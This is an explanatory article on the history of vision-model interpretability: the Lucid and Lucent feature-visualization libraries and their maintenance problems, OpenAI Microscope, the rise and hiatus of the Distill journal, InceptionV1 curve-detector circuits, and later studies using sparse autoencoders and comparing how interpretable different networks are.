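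Users can also replace the network. According to Lucid's model notebook, the library had a consistent interface for 27 vision models by version 0.3. The notebook draws a channel of InceptionV4, a later and larger relative of InceptionV1, using the same function with a different layer name. It also redraws the photograph of the puppy and the kitten from InceptionV4's activations. Layer names differ between networks, so the notebook shows how to list them.

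### A notebook for each figure

From 2018 on, the researchers put links beside many figures in their Distill articles. Each link opens a notebook with the figure's code in Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a browser. The code runs on Google's computers, so readers don't need to install anything, and they can turn on a free graphics processor to speed it up. Google promised that readers could reproduce the visualizations in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* by clicking a button.

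This made claims easier to check, since a reader who suspected that the group had hand-picked a channel could change 476 to 477 and see what came out. The notebooks also documented settings that an article left out. The random backgrounds for transparent pictures and the running average of Gram matrices, for example, are easier to understand from the code than from the prose. But the group wrote the notebook for the 2017 article after the article came out, and it reproduces only some of the article's results.

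Each notebook begins by installing a fixed version of Lucid, so later changes to the library could not break earlier figures. The notebook for the 2017 article uses 0.0.5, the tutorial 0.2.3 and the model notebook 0.3. The notebooks did not fix the version of TensorFlow, the Google machine-learning software that Lucid runs on, and used whichever version Colab supplied. Lucid did not install TensorFlow either. Its maintainers explain in the README file that requiring either the ordinary version or the one for graphics processors could conflict with the copy a user already had.

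### How the notebooks stopped working

Lucid's code depends on how TensorFlow 1 works, where a program builds a complete graph of its calculations before running it. TensorFlow 2, which Google released in 2019, normally runs each calculation immediately, and Lucid was never adapted to it. When Colab made TensorFlow 2 the default, the maintainers advised users to add the line `%tensorflow_version 1.x` before loading Lucid.

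That no longer works because Colab has stopped supporting the command, so a programmer made a fork (a modified copy) of Lucid that runs on TensorFlow 2. Some older copies of the notebooks also contain code that only works in Python 2. The tutorial uses it to join lists of rotation angles, and the model notebook uses it to print.

By then few people were working on the library. The code is in TensorFlow's account on GitHub, a code-sharing website, but the maintainers described Lucid as research code and "not an official Google product". They were volunteers who could not offer much technical support. Version 0.3.10, published on March 19, 2021, added CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on images and their captions. According to the release notes, this release was the first "in a while" and was mainly meant to test whether the publishing system still worked.

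Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository's creation to January 25, 2018, and its last change to February 6, 2023. Its January 2025 entry lists the repository as archived, with 85 unresolved issues, so the archiving took place between February 2023 and January 2025. People can still read and copy the code, but nobody can change it there.

### OpenAI Microscope

After several members of the group moved to OpenAI, they used Lucid to make pictures in advance for people who did not want to run any code. In April 2020 OpenAI published Microscope, a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in a small set of image networks. OpenAI's announcement, *Microscope*, gives the number of networks as eight in its opening and nine further down. The networks included AlexNet, InceptionV1 and a version of ResNet, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches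 Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. The collection contained millions of images, which others could reuse under a Creative Commons license.

For each unit, a visitor could see a feature visualization and the photographs that activated it most. InfoQ (2020) also describes plots of how units responded to families of synthetic images. Such plots can show, for example, whether a channel that seems to detect curves responds most strongly to a particular orientation.

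OpenAI's main argument for the site was that looking up a neuron took seconds, while generating its visualization took minutes. The researchers said this speed helped them find unexpected features, such as detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse texture. Visualizing a set of networks systematically can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, which many outsiders could not afford.

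Every neuron also had its own web address. If a researcher claimed that the car detector in mixed4c, channel 447, was built from a wheel detector and a window detector in mixed4b, channels 373 and 237, a skeptic could open all three pages. The links also made clear which network the claim was about, a source of confusion that OpenAI joked about in the announcement, asking "which of the five versions of InceptionV1 are we talking about again?"

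KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* presented Lucid as a new OpenAI release, although Google had published it two years earlier.

OpenAI's announcement was still on the company's website in August 2026, but it is uncertain whether Microscope itself still runs.

### Lucent, the PyTorch version

Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid for PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow. The adaptation, Lucent, appeared in May 2020, and Tom Lieberum later developed it further and documented it. Lucent keeps Lucid's structure, and the call for channel 476 is `render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a:476")`. It also has versions of several Lucid notebooks, including those for the diversity term, activation grids and style transfer.

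Lucent is in better condition than Lucid, but not good condition. Its developers still label it "pre-alpha", an early stage of development. Lim wrote in 2024 that he hadn't worked on it for a long time, though Ecosyste.ms recorded a change as late as March 2025 and did not list the repository as archived. Another programmer, who describes Lucent as apparently abandoned, forked it because it no longer worked with Colab's current versions of PyTorch and kornia, an image-processing library.

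There is also an error in Lucent's copy of InceptionV1. While studying the network's curve detectors, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared the copy with the TensorFlow original and found differences in local response normalization, a step that weakens a channel's activation when neighboring channels are also strongly active. The step replaces an activation a with

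a / (k + αS)^β

where S is the sum of the squared activations of the channel and its neighbors at the same position. liv0617 (2024), in *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1*, the correction to which Gorton's paper links, shows how to read the right values from the original network file. For the second of the two normalization layers, k is 2, α is 0.0001 and β is 0.5. Lucent had the wrong values for both k and α.

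α is easy to get wrong because PyTorch divides it by the number of neighboring channels, here 10, and TensorFlow does not. Suppose ten channels each have an activation of 100, so the sum of their squares, S, is 100,000. The original network divides each activation by √(2 + 10), or about 3.5. A PyTorch copy with the same α divides by √(2 + 1), or about 1.7, so its output is twice as large. To match the original, the PyTorch version needs an α of 0.001.

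Both normalization steps come before mixed3a, so the error affects that layer and every later one. Gorton wrote that it "significantly" changes the network's behavior, though according to the correction's description it does not completely break the network. Lucent's uncorrected network gave very different results from published plots of how the curve detectors respond to synthetic curves, and the corrected network reproduced those plots. This is a strong check because it compares numbers from a particular group of neurons with a published result, but it doesn't show how much the error changes the feature visualizations. The correction was still awaiting approval in March 2026, so users have to apply it themselves.

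One of Lucent's tutorials introduces a bigger difference by loading the GoogLeNet from torchvision, PyTorch's own collection of image networks. This network has a similar design to Lucid's version but different trained weights. Channel numbers are arbitrary, so the same number usually refers to unrelated features in the two networks. A reader who looks for the cat-and-car channel under its old number will probably find something else.

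### Xplique, for TensorFlow 2

Xplique is a broader toolbox that also includes attribution methods, ways of scoring them and the concept-finding method CRAFT. Its feature visualization module borrows Lucid's idea of letting users combine objectives. The example in Xplique's README maximizes a class logit plus twice a channel's activation.

Xplique runs on TensorFlow 2, but its developers recommend version 2.15 or earlier, because version 2.16 switched to a new edition of Keras, the part of TensorFlow used to build networks. Xplique's *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2* describes a wrapper that lets PyTorch users run some of the methods, but the feature visualization methods need a TensorFlow model. The user also has to supply the network, so Xplique is better suited to studying a new TensorFlow model than to repeating Google's results on the original InceptionV1.

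### Rerunning the 2017 results

Readers can see the pictures without running anything. Youngjin Shin's *Feature Visualization* playground, online in June 2026, covers more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1 and lets visitors choose among objectives for channels, single neurons, layers, logits, probabilities and combinations of units. Another site, which includes the page *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, follows Microscope's approach. For each neuron, it shows an optimized image and the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most, with the responsible part of each photograph marked. The site describes the optimized image as a "visual hypothesis" about what the neuron detects.

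The most practical way to make the pictures again is to use Lucent with its own InceptionV1, the corrected normalization values, and versions of PyTorch and kornia old enough to work with it. The user should also raise the number of steps from 512 to 2,560 and use the 2017 article's transformations instead of the defaults. Reproducing the curve-detector plots first is a good way to confirm that the network is the right one.

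A researcher who needs the original network without any conversion can run Lucid on a local computer with TensorFlow 1 and Python 3.7 or earlier. This takes more work to set up but avoids the errors that a port can introduce. The pictures still won't match the published ones pixel for pixel, because every run starts from different random noise.

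## How did Distill publish research, and why did it stop?

Readers reached Lucid's notebooks through links in Distill, the web journal that Olah and Carter founded. Readers of the activation atlas need to zoom in and switch between layers, but a conventional journal would have reduced it to still pictures in a PDF. Olah and Carter thought that explanations and interactive figures were scarce mainly because few people counted them as real scientific publications. They expected that if a journal with the usual formalities accepted such work, researchers would get academic credit for it and produce more. After several years of running the journal, the editors decided that this theory was wrong.

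### Research debt

The essay *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares learning a research subject to climbing a mountain. Each generation adds stones to the top, so the climb gets longer, and people treat it as a rite of passage when they could be building paths and staircases. Olah and Carter call the missing work of explanation research debt, after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time at first and cause trouble later. Research debt includes unclear writing, but also ideas that lack a good notation or a helpful picture, and finding one can take as much insight as the original discovery.

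An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If each researcher in a field spends *a* hours explaining their own idea and *b* hours understanding each of *N* others, each spends *a* + *bN* hours in total. Suppose a quick explanation takes 40 hours to write and 2 hours to understand, while a careful one takes 80 hours to write and half an hour to understand. With 10 other researchers in the field, each person spends 40 + 20 = 60 hours if everyone writes quick explanations and 80 + 5 = 85 hours if everyone writes careful ones. With 100 others, the totals are 240 hours for quick explanations and 130 for careful ones.

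But the author does the work of explaining carefully, and the readers get the benefit. In the larger field, an author who spends 40 extra hours saves other people 150 hours and gains nothing directly. Olah and Carter thought that most good researchers didn't find explanation worth the time it took away from new results, and that few deliberately made their work look difficult. People who wanted to write explanations had no career path and few examples to follow, because the research community did not regard explanations as a real contribution. In *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the text of Distill's home page, the editors also complained that authors had to wrap unconventional work in "proxy papers" to get credit, which made more work for the author and divided the readers' attention.

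### The launch and the prize

Distill had been publishing informally since September 2016. It officially launched on March 20, 2017, when Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal on Google's research blog and Nielsen (2017) announced it for Y Combinator, a startup investor with a research arm called YC Research. DeepMind published a statement of support, and OpenAI was also a partner. Carter and Olah were the founding editors, and the steering committee included Michael Nielsen and DeepMind's Shakir Mohamed.

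Distill's articles had the permanent identifiers that publishers use, appeared in Google Scholar, and were free to read. The editors refused articles that were substantially the same as work already formally published elsewhere, because they did not want people to see Distill as a place for blog posts accompanying the real paper.

The backers also funded annual prizes of $10,000 for outstanding explanations of machine learning. According to Distill's description of the prize, the initial $125,000 came from Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000 and administered the prize, which was legally separate from the journal. The committee hoped to choose the first winners by the end of February 2018. By August it had 59 submissions but no winner, partly because several were lecture series many hours long, which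 the committee had no good way to judge.

### How an article was made

The editors ran the journal much as programmers run a software project. By the time of their final rules, which Distill still displays, an article went through these steps:

1. The authors wrote it as a web page, using Distill's template, and kept the files in a GitHub repository, which recorded every change. They could keep the repository private during review.
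2. An editor took about one to four weeks to decide whether the article suited the journal.
3. The editor recruited outside reviewers, who wrote their comments in the repository's issue tracker, where programmers normally report bugs. This took about one to three months.
4. If the editor accepted the article, the repository became public, along with the reviews.
5. Readers could then raise new objections in the same place. If the authors ignored a serious one, the editors could display it in the article's margin.

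Reviewers considered whether an article advanced the field's discussion, how well it communicated and whether the authors were open about its weaknesses. Authors could decide whether to release the reviews of a rejected article.

An article often took its authors more than 100 hours. Few researchers had the design skills the journal expected, so in the early years the editors helped them redraw diagrams and rewrite text. This could take 20 to 80 hours per article, which the editors volunteered on top of their regular jobs.

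The work sometimes improved the research itself. In *Why Momentum Really Works*, Gabriel Goh explained a common training technique in which each step keeps some of the speed of the previous ones. According to the editors, Goh discovered gaps in his own understanding while building an interactive diagram of it. The editors chose this single example, but it fits the kind of benefit that *Research Debt* had predicted.

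Six weeks after the launch, David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, examined the journal's format in *Distill*, a 2017 post on DSHR's Blog. He loaded an article about t-SNE, the layout method that the group later used for its class atlases, and turned off his laptop's Wi-Fi. The interactive examples kept working because the browser had already downloaded all the code, so in principle an archive could preserve the article as well as it could preserve a PDF. Rosenthal warned that this would not be true of articles that needed a data center. He also warned that discussions of the articles might disappear because they were on GitHub, which was not an archive. His warning about data centers proved correct when the Lucid notebooks stopped working after Google changed the software on its servers.

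### When the editors were also the authors

Olah was an author of all three of the group's main interpretability articles in Distill and an editor of the journal. For each of these articles, somebody else took over as acting editor:

| Article | Acting editor | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | Ian Goodfellow | Three anonymous |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) | Justin Gilmer | Qiqi Yan, Guillaume Alain, one anonymous |
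| *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) | Phillip Isola | David Bau, two anonymous |

*Feature Visualization* states that it could not have been published without Goodfellow, a steering committee member who was handling such cases because the journal had no formal procedure yet. Bau was a well-qualified reviewer for the atlases because his team had counted the channels that detect recognizable concepts.

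Distill's August 2018 rules required an acting editor "at arm's length to the authors". Goodfellow and Gilmer, who had served before the rule existed, could judge the articles independently of the journal's editors, but both worked at Google Brain, the authors' employer.

Kent Anderson, a former publisher of medical journals, complained mainly about Google's role in Distill. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), he counted 21 Google employees among 26 authors and noted that Google owned the journal's web address. Carter and Olah had called Distill "an independent organization", but Anderson found no record of it as a separate legal entity. He emailed the editors and an adviser to ask about the journal's purpose, and none of them replied.

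Anderson also wrote that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors. The 12 are the author credits of only three people, one of whom, Satyanarayan, became an editor after his article came out. On Distill's list, the ten articles that Anderson counted have 15 different authors. Editors were therefore a fifth of the authors rather than nearly half, but a count by article supports Anderson's concern, because Olah, Carter or both wrote or co-wrote seven of the ten.

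Anderson suspected that Google kept its name off the journal to avoid the legal liabilities of a publisher, but he gave no direct evidence. When a reader pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had also had journals, he replied that those carried the company's name. His demand for transparency is reasonable, though his article gives no evidence that Google influenced an editorial decision. He advised Distill to separate from Google and appoint an editorial board and managers. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, answered on downes.ca that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt.

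### The first year in numbers

Two months after Anderson's criticism, the editors published their own assessment, *Distill Update 2018*. By then Distill had published 12 papers and attracted more than a million readers and over 2.9 million page views. Its papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar, which the editors said would place Distill in the top 2 percent of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index. They called the comparison "somewhat unfair", because a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily publish mostly influential ones. An average over 12 papers also depends heavily on one or two successes. If the index's figures did not come from Google Scholar, which counts citations from a wider range of documents, that difference also favored Distill.

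More than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3 percent of those who had viewed an article that linked to one, so these articles must have had roughly 200,000 readers. The editors were pleased, because going from reading a paper to testing it is normally a big jump. The figure does not show how many of those who opened a notebook ran their own experiments. Most readers never opened one, so for them the value of a Distill article had to come from its text and diagrams.

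The editors were less satisfied with how they ran the journal. They were overworked, and reviews had become slow and indecisive. They stopped promising to mentor authors and said they would consider only complete articles. They also planned to recruit more editors and eventually to cover other sciences, since few people were interested in both machine learning and this style of writing.

### Do interactive articles help readers?

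Distill aimed to make research easier to understand, but readership and citations don't measure understanding. In 2020 the journal published *Communicating with Interactive Articles*, in which Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen, Jeffrey Heer and Polo Chau reviewed evidence from research on education, journalism and visualization. They concluded that interactive articles are more engaging and can improve recall and learning, but added that "we do not know that much about them".

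Hohman told Storybench, an online magazine about digital storytelling, that interactive techniques in journalism give a "moderate boost in information retention". This offers some support for the format, but remembering a news story is different from understanding how a neural network works. Conlen wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, that interactive articles are difficult and costly to make, and that authors get little guidance on design, partly because there is little evidence of how people use the articles.

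To judge the format by the argument in *Research Debt*, we would need to know how much time it saves each reader. If it saved 50,000 readers 10 minutes each, the total would be more than 8,000 hours, which would easily justify several hundred hours of work. But if most readers only play with the diagrams and learn no more than they would from a well-drawn still picture, the extra work is wasted. An experiment could test how well readers understand two versions of the same Distill article, one with interactive diagrams and one with still ones. Without such a comparison, the main evidence is the enthusiasm of readers who chose to read the articles.

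### Why the editors stopped

On July 2, 2021, the editors announced a one-year break that might become permanent. They let articles already under review continue, and two on graph neural networks appeared after the announcement. The main reason given in *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) was that the editors no longer believed the theory on which they had founded the journal. They no longer thought that a journal made institutions take unconventional work more seriously, because open-minded institutions accepted good articles wherever they appeared and conservative ones did not change their view. They also no longer thought that authors had been waiting for a place to publish. They now thought that the main obstacle was the effort such articles take and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills they require.

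They gave no data on hiring or promotion, so their claim about institutions rests on experience. Their claim about authors has better support. Apart from two editorials, the journal lists only 30 entries over five years, two of which are collections of several articles. Olah is an author of 12 of the 30. High standards and slow reviews also kept the number down, so the short list alone does not prove that few people wanted to write for Distill. But the 59 submissions for the prize show that people were already producing explanations without the journal's help.

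Mentoring authors also conflicted with judging their articles. An editor might spend more than 50 hours on an author's diagrams and then have to decide whether to reject the article. The advice often came too late, after the authors had settled on the article's basic structure. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors. Accepting would have rewarded the editor fairly, but it would also have created a conflict of interest and given critics another article by an editor to object to.

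The editors thought their own articles were among the best things about Distill, since few others were willing to put so much work into the format. Outsiders saw these articles as a sign of corruption, so the editors held back several they considered valuable. They argued that if a structure makes a public service look corrupt, the structure may be at fault. This describes their difficulty fairly but doesn't answer Anderson's objection, because readers can't tell whether an editor's article got a rigorous review.

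Several volunteers burned out, which the editors attributed partly to these conflicting goals and partly to standards that nobody could meet. Reviews slowed until authors had much the same experience as at an ordinary journal. The editors also worried that Distill might discourage others from starting something better. They decided against handing it to new editors because they wanted to preserve its character.

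The editors did not propose paying for the work they could no longer do for free. Rosenthal had asked in 2017 how the journal would cover its costs, since it charged authors nothing and the endowment was for prizes. Salaried designers could have done much of the editors' work on diagrams without also having to decide whether to accept the article. But the journal would have needed money to pay them, and money from Google would have strengthened Anderson's objection.

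### Where such work appears now

The editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites. They pointed to David Ha, whose team put its *World Models* article on a separate site using Distill's free template and GitHub's web hosting. A separate site makes credit clearer, because an article on one company's blog can seem to belong to that company even if half its authors work elsewhere. For authors who wanted a venue, the editors suggested VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI.

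They also doubted that routine peer review was worth the effort for papers with only a handful of readers. They had seen reviewers work much harder when the subject mattered to the field and the review counted as a contribution. For a disputed 2019 paper on adversarial examples, for instance, Distill published six comments from other researchers and the authors' replies.

Much of the interpretability research that followed took the editors' advice. Olah's team at Anthropic publishes its work on language models as web pages in the Transformer Circuits Thread, in a format much like Distill's. Youngjin Shin's playground for InceptionV1 is also an independent website. Self-publishing lets researchers release work as soon as it is ready and use any kind of figure, but no acting editor has to approve the work, and it may appear without reviews.

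Since 2022, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had a track for blog posts. Reviewers assess the posts much as they assess papers, and authors usually use a layout based on Distill's. The track revives part of the founders' theory, because a blog post can earn the credit of acceptance at a well-known conference. Reviewers don't spend 50 hours redrawing the diagrams, however, so authors need design skills of their own.

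Some newer tools try to reduce that burden or avoid the choice between formats. Living Papers turns one manuscript into both a PDF and an interactive web page, so an author can submit to a conventional journal without writing a second version. *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), a blog post from the Topos Institute, a mathematics research organization, uses Distill as the model for discussing how new technology could make research easier to understand.

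## Why did so many studies use InceptionV1, and do their findings hold for other networks?

All three of the group's main interpretability articles in Distill examine InceptionV1, and so does the 2020 to 2021 series on neural "circuits". The Google researchers picked it in 2018 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. They did not know why the neurons seemed that way, but they hoped that finding out would help people design networks that are easier to interpret. Habit probably played a part too, since the DeepDream notebook already used InceptionV1 by default.

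Studying the same network let researchers build on one another's results. *Feature Visualization* came with an appendix of pictures of all the channels, and a channel keeps its number as long as people use the same trained weights. In 2020 the researchers could therefore return to the cat-and-car channel under its old number. They also sorted the 1,056 channels in the network's first five layers into families, such as curve detectors and boundary detectors, and published the list as data files. They considered some of these families real and others merely convenient. However, conclusions drawn from one network might not apply to any other.

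### Ten curve detectors

In the first article of the series, published in March 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed studying circuits, which are small sets of features and the weights that connect them. If a researcher knows what the channels in two neighboring layers detect, the weights between them should make sense.

Many researchers doubted that networks contain meaningful features, so the group chose curves as a convincing test case. Nearly everybody accepts that the first layer of an image classifier detects edges, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and the channels that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined ten such channels in mixed3b, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. They expected the work to take a week, but it took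 months.

They began with feature visualization. Every image optimized for these channels shows a curve, even with the diversity term, so the channels are unlikely to have a second, unrelated meaning. But optimization finds only what activates a channel most strongly, and a channel might also respond weakly to something different.

To check the weaker responses, Cammarata labeled more than 800 images for channel 379 without seeing how strongly each activated it. He sorted them into curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images with no curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But the channel is active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images that count as curves activate it weakly or not at all.

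The researchers argued that counting activations understates the importance of rare, strong ones, because these have a larger effect on the next layer. They therefore multiplied each activation by its frequency, so an activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images counts as much as one of 50 that occurs once in 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the channel's output.

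The researchers attributed the remaining 45 percent to labeling errors and noisy images. When they drew the features in mixed3a that had activated the channel, many images that Cammarata had labeled as having no curve turned out to contain a faint one. He had also found it hard to judge subtle curves after looking at hundreds of images. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers used pictures derived from the network to decide whether its activations or Cammarata's labels were right. Having a second person label the same images would have been a more independent check.

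The experiments with drawn curves do not depend on anyone's labels. A program drew curves at many angles and radii, and some activated a channel up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Color and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated the channels less than curves did, and rounding the angles off increased the response. But the detectors are fragile, since tiny changes in angle or radius sometimes changed an activation by several standard deviations.

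Finally, the researchers took photographs that activated one curve detector and rotated them. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of the channel with the next preferred angle rose, which is good evidence that the ten channels detect rotated versions of one pattern. But they don't cover every angle equally well. The measurements show two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers thought other channels, which respond to curves at two very different angles, helped fill them.

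### How the weights assemble a curve

The other arguments come from the weights. Mixed3a contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each curve detector in mixed3b. When the two detectors prefer the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the mixed3b detector responds when small curves line up along a larger one. When they prefer opposite angles, the weights along the same path are negative.

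In an example with invented numbers, the path crosses five positions. The weights along it are 1 for small curves at the matching angle and −1 for small curves at the opposite angle, and the constant b is −6. A clean curve that activates the matching detector at 2 in all five positions gives 10 − 6 = 4. A curve that breaks off after three positions gives 6 − 6 = 0. A wavy texture that activates both detectors at 2 in all five positions gives 10 − 10 − 6 = −6, which the layer replaces with zero. Without the negative weights, the texture would give 4, the same as the clean curve.

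The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred angle, so the ten channels use rotated copies of nearly the same design. The grids are slightly simplified. InceptionV1 uses a layer of 1 × 1 filters to reduce the number of channels before the 5 × 5 filters, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the step between them that replaces negative values with zero.

Researchers who understand a design should be able to rebuild it. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the group set all the weights of a small network by hand, without training. Its curve detectors responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of angles and radii. This is stronger evidence that they understood the design than any of the pictures, because a network built on a misunderstanding of the weights would probably not have worked. The result shows that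 the design is enough to detect curves. InceptionV1 also has many smaller weights whose purpose the researchers did not understand, and these may have effects that the drawn curves didn't reveal.

The same approach worked for features nobody had expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes channels that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They probably help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and his co-authors also traced dog-head detectors through four layers. Separate sets of channels detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set suppresses the other. Later channels combine the two and respond to heads facing either way.

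### Do other networks learn the same features?

Olah and his co-authors also made the more ambitious claim, which they called universality, that different networks trained for different tasks form similar features and connect them in similar ways. If so, findings about InceptionV1 could contribute to a catalogue covering many networks, which they imagined as a "periodic table of visual features". Otherwise, researchers would have to study each important network from the beginning.

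"Zoom In" described its evidence that the same features form in different networks as "anecdotal". It reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer residual network. Similar features appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, so the animals in ImageNet cannot be the only cause. But all these networks were convolutional and had learned from photographs.

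Earlier studies had found that neurons in different networks often have highly correlated activations, but correlated neurons do not necessarily detect the same thing. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would usually be active in the same photographs. Evidence that two detectors match is somewhat more persuasive if they share details that nobody would expect. Curve detectors in many networks, including some trained on Places365, respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. One experiment on a macaque's visual cortex found a similar preference, though the researchers considered this weak evidence. But combing might also come from the photographs, in which wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim.

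### Returning with sparse autoencoders

The Circuits researchers had treated individual channels as the units of the network, though they knew some features might be spread over several channels. In 2024 Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for such features in the same five early layers. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as inputs. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training photograph, favoring those with strong activations because most positions show background. In mixed3a and mixed3b, each autoencoder covered only the channels from one filter size. In mixed3b these were the 5 × 5 filters, which produce most of the curve detectors.

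Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles in the gaps between them. Gorton tested both kinds with drawn curves, as Cammarata and his co-authors had. The autoencoder was not trained on these drawings, so the match is good evidence that the new features detect curves. The network evidently represents curves at these in-between angles with combinations of channels, none of which is a curve detector for that angle. The 2020 description of the ten known channels was correct, but the list was incomplete.

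The autoencoders also explained some channels that had puzzled the group. Channel 44 of the second layer had not fit into any of the families. Gorton's autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrasts and edges. Channel 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur.

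The most informative case was channel 359 of mixed3b, one of those that respond to curves at two different angles. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each angle and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties on active features. As the penalty rose, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but also means the features found depend partly on the penalty. Gorton called the work a "very early report" and presented examples without counting how many features were interpretable.

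Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, tested whether filters of one size specialize in one kind of feature in the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic channels are common. These autoencoders keep the 32 most active features for each activation vector and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. In mixed4b and mixed4c, the features that relied on 5 × 5 filters often detected animals facing a particular way or in a particular part of the picture. In mixed4d, they were more often specific to certain kinds of dog, while color features relied mainly on 1 × 1 filters.

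The evidence for specialization is weaker than these examples suggest. Bozoukov calls a feature in mixed4c specialized because about 40 percent of its "total norm" lies in the channels from the 5 × 5 filters, which are 64 of the layer's 512. A direction spread evenly over the whole layer would have 12.5 percent of its squared length in those channels, but 35 percent of its length. The preprint does not make clear whether "total norm" means length or squared length. If it means length, 40 percent is only slightly more than an even spread would give.

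A sparse autoencoder also assumes that each feature is a single direction. The interpretability company Goodfire argues that this misses features with several dimensions, and has developed a method that looks for groups of directions instead. Goodfire reports that these groups explain the activations of vision models better. Curves may be an example of such a feature, because a curve can have any angle. Ten channels, or any number of autoencoder features, would then divide a continuous range into somewhat arbitrary pieces, and it would make little sense to ask how many curve detectors are missing.

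### Are newer networks easier to interpret?

There were two reasons to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand than InceptionV1. A network with more channels has less need to store several features in one channel. Networks trained on more photographs also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use the same features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested these ideas by comparing nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. InceptionV1 was the smallest, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million or so.

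They chose 84 units at random from each network. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. The participant then picked which of two new photographs activated it more, so guessing would score 50 percent. Thirty people judged each unit.

When the example images were real photographs, people scored about 80 percent for every network. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and people scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The team had planned the experiment to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. The results do not support the hope that size alone makes single channels clearer, at least among the sizes tested.

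These results also cast some doubt on the original reason for studying InceptionV1. If its channels were much more meaningful than those of other networks, people should have done much better on it with photographs, and they did not. With feature visualizations, they did better on InceptionV1 than on every other network except a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, on which they did about as well. But researchers had spent years adjusting feature visualization to make InceptionV1's pictures look good, so the group's impression that the network was unusually meaningful may have come partly from how well its own methods suited that network.

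Zimmermann and his co-authors tried to make the comparison fair. They found that no single number of steps or diversity weight suited every network, and that the best weight could differ between units in the same layer. Their program therefore ran for at least 2,500 steps and until the gradients became small. It then searched for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. They did not revisit all the other choices made for InceptionV1, so some of its advantage may remain.

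The experiment tested one unit at a time, so a network that spreads its features over many units would score badly even if the features were clear. Zimmermann and his co-authors acknowledged this limitation, which matters most for vision transformers.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers. The version studied most in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) has 12 blocks and uses 768 numbers per patch. Each block first exchanges information between patches, using three further lists called keys, queries and values. A feed-forward layer then expands each patch's list to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number and compresses the result back to 768.

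Standard feature visualization worked on the 3,072 numbers in the feed-forward layer, but on the keys, queries and values it produced mostly high-frequency noise, especially in the deeper blocks. The keys, queries and values are shorter lists of numbers, and Ghiasi and his co-authors think they have to hold too many features at once, as superposition would suggest. The nonlinear function in the feed-forward layer may also help, because it acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately, which could encourage features to line up with single units. Since the feed-forward layer differs in both ways, it isn't clear from this experiment which difference mattered.

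With this change, much of what researchers had seen in InceptionV1 reappeared. Early blocks of the transformer detect edges and textures, and later ones detect parts of objects and then whole objects. Judging by its optimized image, one unit in the fifth block seemed to detect gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. Ghiasi and his co-authors made such images for 38 models, though they judged the images by eye.

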